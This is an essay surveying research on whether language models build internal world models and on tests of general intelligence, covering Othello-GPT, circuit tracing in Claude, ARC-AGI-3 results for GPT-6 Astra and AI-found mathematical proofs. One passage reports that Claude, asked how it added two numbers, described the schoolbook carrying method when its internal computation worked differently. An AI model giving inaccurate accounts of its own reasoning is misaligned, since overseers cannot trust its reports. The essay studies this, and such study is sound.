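In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes could recover the coordinates of places from the activations of Meta's Llama-2. Many readers took this as a sign that the model had learned a map of the world. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues responded with a control experiment in *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024). They added random noise to the coordinates of places from the same data, mixed in many irrelevant numbers and passed everything through a small untrained network. A linear probe of this network still recovered the places' approximate locations.

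They also found meaningful patterns without a neural network. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted totals that capture the most variation, to the interest rates on US government bonds. The first two totals closely tracked the average interest rate and the gap between long-term and short-term rates, although the method has no understanding of the economy.

The map experiment is limited as a challenge to Gurnee and Tegmark's result because the untrained network received blurred coordinates as part of its input. Llama-2 received only names, so any information about location in its activations, beyond what the spelling of the names provided, had to come from training. But the experiment shows that activations can correlate with facts about the world even when a network has learned nothing, so a correlation alone is weak evidence of understanding.

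Spelling gives away a surprising amount about location. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained simple programs on groups of two to four letters from each name. Their predictions scored 0.61 for places around the world, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Garg calls this score the floor and measures how much of the remaining distance a probe covers:

share recovered = (probe's score − floor) ÷ (best possible score − floor)

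If the maximum score is 1, a probe that scores 0.80 covers 78 per cent of the distance from a floor of 0.10 to the maximum, but only half the distance from a floor of 0.60. The published probes of Llama-2 covered 63 to 77 per cent of the distance from floor to maximum for places in the world and in the United States, so the model holds geographical information that the spelling does not supply. For places within New York City, the probes scored 0.22 on a small version of Llama-2 and 0.36 on a large one, against a floor of 0.33, so they give no evidence of a map of the city.

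Garg also rechecked probes that other researchers had trained to tell true statements from false ones. After training on comparisons of numbers, the probes judged with 97 per cent accuracy whether Spanish–English translations were correct. A program that saw only the wording did no better than chance, so wording cannot explain the probes' success.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

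Othello is a board game in which players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours on the board, which depend on the earlier moves.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, and the model learned to predict the next one. The researchers did not give it a board or the rules, or tell it which squares were neighbours. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. The researchers also trained a copy without any games that opened with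 C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy had an error rate of 0.02 per cent on games it had never seen, so it could not have been relying on memorised games.

A nonlinear probe classified each square as empty, black or white with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained copy of the network. Linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent even on the trained network. The nonlinear probe may therefore have been working out the board state on its own rather than reading it from the network, a possibility that *Agentic Large Language Models* raises.

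*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this worry by training a linear probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The probe got more than 99 per cent of the squares right. Garg found that a program that uses who placed each disc but ignores the changes of colour gets only 81 per cent right, so the network must be keeping track of the changes.

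Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this board. They altered its activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, for example from a white disc to a black one. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 test cases, the original predictions averaged 2.68 errors for the altered board, and the new predictions averaged 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game could produce, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The second result is strong evidence that the network does more than recall familiar positions, because these positions could not have appeared in any legal game.

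### How the network works out the board

Othello-GPT seems to use a large number of local rules to track how discs change colour, whereas a person can learn one rule in a sentence and apply it anywhere on the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a local rule that another team found in 2024 in a single neuron, one of the network's basic units. If a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule does not depend on who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other neurons have to make up for it.

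Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they built a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the neuron will be. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, trees with at most four questions in a row predicted activity well for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

The researchers then switched off the neurons associated with a particular line of discs. For squares away from the centre, the move that this line made legal almost vanished from the predictions in 7.7 per cent of positions. When a different line made the same move legal, it almost vanished in only 0.8 per cent. This difference supports the rules they had found. But the move usually stayed in the predictions, so the network must have other ways to find it.

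The design of language models may favour local rules. Activations pass only from lower layers to higher ones. If the network finishes computing the board state in its fifth layer, the first five layers cannot use it when they process the next move. The network therefore cannot simply keep a board and update it, as a person would.

The local rules are consistent with the earlier result that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. But they are a much less compact way of working out the board than the rules of the game.

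### Intermediate steps in a commercial model

Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters and only predicts moves in Othello. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. Single neurons in such models usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network that approximates the first and is easier to interpret. It has 30 million units, called features, which often respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers diagrammed which features influenced which others, then tested the diagram by changing the activity of those features in Claude itself.

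Researchers gave Claude the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Claude could have linked Dallas directly to Austin, because the two names often occur together, or it could have identified the state first. The researchers' diagram of the model's computation showed both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", and there was also a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude's answer changed to "Sacramento", which would not have happened if it had used only the direct link.

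The researchers chose the name "Texas" for these features, so McDermott's warning about programs called UNDERSTAND applies. But they settled on their labels before measuring the effects of changing the features, and the swap could have failed, so the experiment is evidence for the label.

When Claude added 36 and 59, it estimated the total at about 92 while separately working out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. It combined the two results to get 95. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools of adding the last digits and carrying the one.

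The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. In an academic citation, it helped Claude predict that volume 36 of a journal had appeared in 1995. The journal began in 1960, so 1959 plus 36 gives the year. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from these successes. Even in those cases, they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The examples prove that Claude sometimes takes an intermediate step without writing it down, but not how often it does.

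### Symbol-like mechanisms

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task that a model cannot solve by relying on which words tend to appear together. Each sequence follows the pattern ABA or ABB with random words. After "cat moon cat" and "tree salt tree", for example, "lamp fish" should continue with "lamp". Gary Marcus and others used such patterns in a 1999 study of rule learning in seven-month-old infants. Meta's Llama3-70B completed 95 per cent of the sequences correctly.

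The researchers traced this ability to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. Some heads in the early layers label each word by its role, A or B. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in the later layers find the word that has this role in the current sequence. The roles work like variables in a program, since each can stand for any word.

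To check that the heads represent roles and not particular words, Yang and colleagues used pairs of sequences in which the same word has different roles. The last word of "cat moon cat" has role A, while the last word of "moon cat cat" has role B. If they copy the relevant activations from ABB sequences into ABA ones, the model should continue "lamp fish" with "fish" instead of "lamp". They scored each head by

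s = (preference for "fish" over "lamp" after copying) − (the same preference before copying)

A high score means that copying the head's activations moved the answer in the predicted direction. Disabling the highest-scoring heads quickly brought the probability of the right answer close to zero. When the researchers disabled low-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all the heads to lower the probability as much.

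The roles were not perfectly abstract, because the activations also kept some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why a model's reasoning, like people's, can depend on the subject matter.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, investigated when networks develop such mechanisms. They trained small networks from scratch on a similar task and recorded the activations at the third word of the example. They averaged these over many ABA examples to get e_A, and over many ABB examples to get e_B. In a new ABA example, they replaced the activations z with

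z − e_A + e_B

A network that represents the role separately from the word should now answer as if the example were ABB. Li and Webb use the term "flip rate" for the share of cases in which the answer switches.

When networks with a vocabulary of 100 words first reached 95 per cent accuracy, those trained on two patterns had a flip rate of only 5 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for those trained on ten. In another experiment, each word appeared only as A or only as B during training. Networks with the small vocabulary did almost perfectly on new sequences that kept these roles but failed when the researchers reversed them.

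These results support the sceptics' point that equal scores can come from different methods. They also count against the view that networks learn only associations between words, because varied training data produced the abstract mechanism, even in networks without attention heads. Li and Webb's networks identified the pattern with the same kind of heads as Llama3-70B, but they applied it to new words in a different way.

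### Accurate orbits without gravity

A network can also make excellent predictions without learning the law behind them. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the orbits of planets, and it predicted their paths very accurately. They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, which gives the force between masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r as

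F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant. Their method was to adapt the network to a new task with a small amount of information and study how it extrapolated. When the new task was to predict forces, the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law. A program that searches for formulas to fit data found that they followed a nonsensical law instead.

A network can predict orbits accurately without learning Newton's law. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and fitting an ellipse to a planet's past positions gives good predictions. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that small changes to a network and its training determine whether it fits ellipses or computes gravitational forces. Networks that treated position as a continuous quantity and had learned to tolerate small errors fitted ellipses. Those that were also made to rely on the recent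 past computed forces instead. A short history suits the force calculation because it needs only the planet's current position and velocity, whereas fitting an ellipse takes a longer stretch of the orbit.

The failure that Vafa and colleagues found is therefore not inherent in this type of network. But the later researchers knew which law they wanted and built in a preference for it, so their success is weak evidence that such laws emerge without help.

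### Three questions about a mechanism

The three questions that Berti and colleagues ask about emergence, in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, get different answers for these findings:

| Finding | Simple structure tracks the ability? | Changing it changes the behaviour? | Details unnecessary for prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates in Llama-2 | Partly | Probes cannot tell | Probes cannot tell |
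| Othello-GPT's board | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Claude's step from Dallas to Texas | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude's addition | Yes | Yes | No |
| Roles A and B in Llama3-70B | Yes, approximately | Yes | Not shown |
| Gravity in the orbit network | No | No structure to change | No |

Othello-GPT comes closest to passing all three. Singh and colleagues replaced the neurons that decision trees described well with those trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately, so the finer details of those neurons mattered little. But more than half the neurons in the sixth layer had no good short description, so the researchers had to leave them in place.

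The case for Claude is weaker on the third question. Anthropic's researchers, whom Krakauer and colleagues quote, say that a faithful description of its mechanisms apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". A sufficient description of Llama3-70B would have to predict the 5 per cent of sequences the model gets wrong as well as those it gets right, but Yang and colleagues analysed only sequences it got right.

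Failing the third question is evidence against emergence in the complexity-science sense, but not necessarily against reasoning. The swap from Texas to California shows that Claude used an intermediate step, even if the rest of the network is complicated.

### From one mechanism to general intelligence

A mechanism for one task is not evidence of general intelligence, even if it passes all three tests. A language model could have thousands of separate mechanisms and still fail at any task for which it had none. A mechanism that contributes to many different tasks would be better evidence.

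There is some evidence that models reuse internal features across tasks. Claude used the same arithmetic feature for sums and citations, and many features in its middle layers responded to the same content in English, French and Chinese. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that a probe trained on classic Othello could also be used to edit the network's internal representation of the board in a variant with different rules. These tasks are fairly closely related, though. Vafa and colleagues tested transfer in several domains and found that networks could excel at their training task without applying its underlying principles to new tasks.

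The most suggestive result comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that the heads that predict the next role were largely the same heads that, in other tasks, carry information about what the examples in the prompt call for. Across all heads, measures of these two functions had a correlation of 0.82. The mechanism for completing ABA patterns may therefore be part of a broader capacity for picking up tasks from examples. But they measured the effect of disabling these heads only on the pattern task, so their experiment does not show whether unrelated abilities depend on the same heads.

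All these networks are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama3-70B both date from 2024, and neither could have produced the recent mathematical proofs. Outside researchers can examine activations only in models whose parameters are public. For the strongest models, they have to rely on what the developers choose to investigate and publish.

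## Unfamiliar tasks and new discoveries

Outsiders can still study how the strongest models handle problems that nobody had solved when training ended. A model cannot have memorised an answer that did not exist. How new the problem was determines which other explanations a success rules out.

A new instance is a fresh case of a familiar kind of problem, such as a question from this year's mathematics olympiad. The solver cannot recall the answer, but may have learned a method from thousands of similar questions. A new kind of task, such as a game whose rules nobody has explained, requires the solver to work out a new method. A new idea goes further by adding a concept that the field did not have, as when Einstein proposed that gravity is the curvature of space and time.

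A puzzle can be a new kind of task for one model but only a new example of a familiar one for a model whose developers trained it on thousands of similar puzzles. Something like this seems to have happened with ARC-AGI's coloured-grid puzzles.

### How models caught up with the coloured grids

Chollet made every ARC-AGI puzzle different so that memory would not help. The program that won the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by trying combinations of operations its programmers had written by hand. Competitors relied on this approach for the next three years. In 2024 they reached 53.5 per cent with networks that trained further during the test, and OpenAI's o3 then scored higher.

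A second version, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required more steps, so people took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average instead of 30. The best entry in that year's competition solved 24 per cent. By the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 was scoring above 90 per cent on both versions, as Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that these scores still measured what Chollet intended. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the style of the public ones, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the private puzzles are new instances of a familiar kind. The foundation believes this happened, by accident or design. Its evidence is a reasoning trace from Gemini 3, which received a puzzle as a grid of numbers and wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta.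 ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC-AGI. The trace is good evidence that the model knew the format, though a model could learn it from web pages without training on millions of puzzles.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player must work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to reply. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Later levels combine what the player had to discover in earlier ones.

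To keep the games unfamiliar, the designers made 110 of them private and unlike the 25 public ones. They also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than about half the combined length of two separate programs.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered a game only if at least two people finished it. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve all the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

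The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. For each level it is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the median number among the people who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many actions as they did gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. The limit of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the total. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths, so a model that plays the first two perfectly and then gets stuck scores 20 per cent.

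At launch, ARC-AGI-3 compared models with the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The switch to the median player lowered the standard but made little difference at the time, because every leading model scored below 1 per cent under either rule.

Squaring makes low scores hard to interpret. A model that finishes every level but takes three times as many actions as people scores 11 per cent, and a model that plays a few early levels well and fails the rest might get the same score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) estimated that the average human tester had scored only 48 per cent on the public games.

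### Astra's two scores

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on private games, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages its memory.

With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra chose which notes to carry forward from one move to the next, and the rest of its reasoning was lost. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, preserved Astra's private reasoning between moves and condensed the history when it grew too long. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

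| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More effort generally raised Astra's scores a great deal with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. This suggests that Astra lost points in the standard test mainly because it kept losing track of what it had worked out, not because the games were too hard for it.

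With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The median covers only people who completed the level. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected, as sceptics could have, that models would need far more exploration than people even when they solved a game. It now reports that once a leading model figures out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

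### Whether the harness deserves the credit

In March the foundation had refused to count results that depended on special harnesses. It had asked researchers to build harnesses using three public games and then tested them on the others. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The harness apparently contained strategies that suited some games, so part of the success was due to the people who wrote it.

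OpenAI objected in July that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the sceptical case. Sol had similar memory settings and easier games but scored only 38.3 per cent, so most of the gap between that score and 99.9 per cent must come from differences between the models. The adapter also supplies no strategy for any game. It lets a model remember its own thinking, which the human players could do without help.

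Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the further objection that rival developers cannot use the adapter. That is a good reason to compare companies' models on the standard harness, but it is irrelevant to whether Astra can learn the games. The higher score is more informative about that, as long as it is described as a score for the model together with its memory. ARC Prize has decided to publish both scores, and still believes that a future AGI should need only the standard harness.

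In one test using a harness with a code interpreter, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way through a maze, fight guards and predict the movements of patrols. The human players had no interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats results from such tests as the joint performance of Astra and its tools.

### What the games leave out

In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for the state of each game, recording, for instance, the current level, the lengths of moving parts and the order in which to change them. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it vindicating that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world, an approach he had recommended for years. He said the key question is how robust the ability is. A model's notes don't necessarily show how it reaches its decisions, but under the standard harness Astra's notes were the only part of its thinking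 kept after each move, so they probably contained much of what it had learned.

ARC Prize still cautions that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games are deterministic, have fixed goals and lack the complexity of the real world. A player who presses the same key in the same situation always gets the same result, which is not true of a negotiation or a medical treatment.

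The action count also covers only part of what Chollet's definition of intelligence requires. It measures a model's experience within a game but not what the model learned beforehand, including any practice on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could generate lookalike games for training. No published evidence shows that OpenAI did so, but outsiders cannot inspect Astra's training data to rule it out.

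The 99.9 per cent run was also expensive. It cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while people received about $13 per game they attempted. Price is a poor measure of intelligence and will probably fall, but Astra's efficiency in moves did not extend to cost.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics offers harder problems and an unusually clear way to check the answers. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, and the AGI Society lists this score among the evidence for Astra's generality. The best score was about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). But the problem writers knew the answers, so the problems are new instances at best, and a benchmark's answers can leak.

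An open problem has no known solution that could have leaked into a model's training data. In September 2026 OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether a smooth flow of fluid can develop infinite speeds. The proof, which a computer has checked, establishes that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

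A count from December 2026 largely answers the concern that companies might publicise a few successes and keep quiet about the failures. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. Because the list includes the problems that remain open, it provides the denominator that demonstrations usually lack.

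The same analysis tested the idea that AI is good mainly at finding counterexamples, which a system might do by searching through many candidates. The figures for the top 300 problems do not support this idea, since counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results that people had obtained over the previous decade.

Models have trained on many proofs, so proving a theorem is a familiar kind of task, and an open problem is in that respect only a new instance of it. But mathematicians would probably have solved the famous open problems already if familiar methods were enough. A model that solves one must at least have found a combination of methods that many capable people had missed.

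### Which sceptical claims survive

Evidence has refuted critics' claims that language models can only repeat what they have read and that they cannot produce correct results beyond their training data. The second claim could still be true if "beyond" excludes every result that uses known methods, but that definition would also exclude most human mathematics.

A more careful claim is that models do well only where their training covers the subject thoroughly and a program can check their answers. *ARC-AGI-3* states both conditions, and the foundation concluded in the spring of 2026 that models' reasoning ability was tied to their knowledge of a field. Astra's success at the foundation's own games counts against the first condition, because the designers kept knowledge of the world out of the games. The evidence fits the second condition better, since a game registers when the player completes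 a level and a proof checker accepts or rejects each step. Marcus expects Astra to do best in fields like these and to run into many problems with open-ended tasks.

To test this, researchers would need unfamiliar tasks in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly, such as interpreting a newly discovered historical archive. Experts could judge the work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it. Their judgements would be less certain than a computer check of a proof, but so are our assessments of people in those fields.

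Models can also struggle with tasks that are easy to check. Basil Halperin, the economist who called the models astounding, asked GPT-5.6 to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he told Roytburg that he had to sit "babysitting it for three hours". This is one anecdote about a model that Astra has since replaced. Still, a person who could do advanced mathematics would rarely need that much help moving playlists.

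The discoveries are also poor evidence that the models can learn quickly from little data. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours amount to as much as 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent, and the models had already been trained on far more text than anyone could read. Nobody can say whether people would have solved the Navier–Stokes problem with less effort, since many mathematicians had worked on it for decades.

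It is also uncertain how to divide the credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Live Science, OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. The computer check shows that the theorem is true but not where the method came from. If the decisive idea came from people, the proof is evidence that AI can carry out a very difficult plan, but not that it can invent one. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, described in Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*, that infinite speeds can arise without any outside force. They relied heavily on AI, so people and models share the credit for that result.

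### Tests that nobody has run on Astra

Researchers have proposed many tests of general intelligence, and a week after Astra's launch the AGI Society compared them with Astra's published results. The results covered mathematics, software, browsing, science, cybersecurity and professional work. Astra's scores were uneven, with 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Nobody had tried some of the proposed tests on Astra. For Turing's imitation game, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models.

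In the Lovelace Test, a system must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. This test may be too easy for a neural network. Developers cannot explain in detail how a language model produces even an ordinary sentence, so their failure to explain a poem would not show that the model is intelligent. Other proposed tests also require physical action. In the Coffee Test, attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and a score on a text-based benchmark cannot substitute for doing so.

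The ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage chose leave out physical work. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, made them the subject of a bet in December 2024. Brundage will donate $20,000 to charity if AI can do fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027, and Marcus will donate $2,000 otherwise. They describe the tasks as falling into groups of different difficulty:

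- Four are within reach of ordinary adults. They appear to be following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate obituaries and learning almost any new video game within hours.
- Two require an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
- Four are at the limit of what people can do: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

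Eight successes would have to include at least two from the hardest group. Roytburg presents the list as a concrete version of the well-educated adult standard, but few such adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, and probably no single person could do eight of the ten. Passing would therefore be strong evidence of generality, but a system's failure would only weakly suggest that it lacked generality.

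On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks. Three days later he estimated that Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). He did not report a trial in either statement. A panel of judges will decide the bet and can do so after the deadline.

Translating proofs may be the closest to success, because OpenAI used Astra to put the Navier–Stokes proof into checkable form. A clarification of the bet suggests a stricter standard of 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence for the video-game task but covers only simple turn-based games. OpenAI also cites a randomised challenge that GPT-5.6 Sol completed in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. The judges would have to decide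 whether a proof such as the one for Navier–Stokes is a "paradigm-shifting" discovery made with little human involvement.

The bet has looser rules on harnesses than ARC Prize does. It allows some tailoring for each task, using perhaps $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but not ten completely separate systems. A pass would therefore be stronger evidence of what people can get from AI with moderate effort than of what a model can do on its own. The tasks involving films, books and screenplays would be especially informative because no program can mark them.

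### Training a model on what people knew in 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, distinguishes solving a conjecture from asking the right question, which he considers the mark of a great scientist, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested testing the second ability by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If yes, it's AGI," he said, according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026).

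The proposal bears on a claim that the mathematical results do not refute. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that a language model could plausibly deduce the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of forming them. In 1915 there were too few observations to infer general relativity from the data, and a deduction cannot produce its own starting premises, so Einstein needed what Zahavy calls a jump from experience to axioms. Finding a difficult proof also takes invention, so the line between deduction and jumping is less sharp than Zahavy's argument suggests. But the equations and the question in the Navier–Stokes problem were already written down, whereas Einstein had to find his equations.

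A real cutoff date is essential, because disguising a famous theory does not work. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which an open model had to pick which of two rival theories reinterpreted the evidence. The model was right 87 per cent of the time when the theories had their usual names, and about half the time, no better than guessing, when they did not. The exception was relativity, which the model picked every time because the formula is recognisable even when its symbols are renamed.

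Training only on old text is difficult because there is so little of it. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens from before 1913. A modern collection of ten trillion tokens is nearly 200 times as large. The old text must also be almost entirely free of later writing. If one token in a million came from later sources, the model would have seen 54,000 such tokens, enough for a short popular book on relativity.

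Modern knowledge can also enter through later training. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a model first trained on text written before 1900, was then trained with reinforcement learning to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as radioactive decay. This is a sensible way to teach a model to notice contradictions, but someone who knows how physics turned out chose the observations and the rewards, and part of Einstein's achievement was seeing which puzzles mattered.

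A model that passed without such help would refute Zahavy's claim that language models cannot form new axioms, at least for models of that design. It would not establish general intelligence, despite what Hassabis said, because the model might be poor at everything except physics. Researchers would also have to count its attempts. If the model proposed 10,000 theories and the researchers picked out general relativity because they already knew it was right, they would have done an important part of the work. The model should have to choose its best theory itself and give reasons that a physicist of 1911 could have assessed. It would still owe part of its success to its training text, which would include special relativity, the geometry of curved spaces and Einstein's own early work on gravity, though Einstein had those too.

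A failure would be much harder to interpret. The model might lack the ability, or it might have had too little text to learn physics well. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity, despite being generally intelligent. Elon Musk similarly objected that the test describes superintelligence rather than AGI, according to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. The test is far too strict as a requirement for general intelligence, but it is still a good test of whether a model can have a fundamentally new idea.

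An easier test would require a simpler discovery than general relativity and be repeated many times. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests artificial worlds with hidden laws, which a model would have to discover by observation. Existing text could not reveal the laws, and researchers could create as many worlds as they liked and test people on the same ones. Models might discover simple laws in these worlds and rediscover old theories from clean historical text, but still produce no comparable new theory of the real world. In that case, the undiscovered laws of physics might be too complicated, or too hard to test, for people or machines to find in the way Einstein did.
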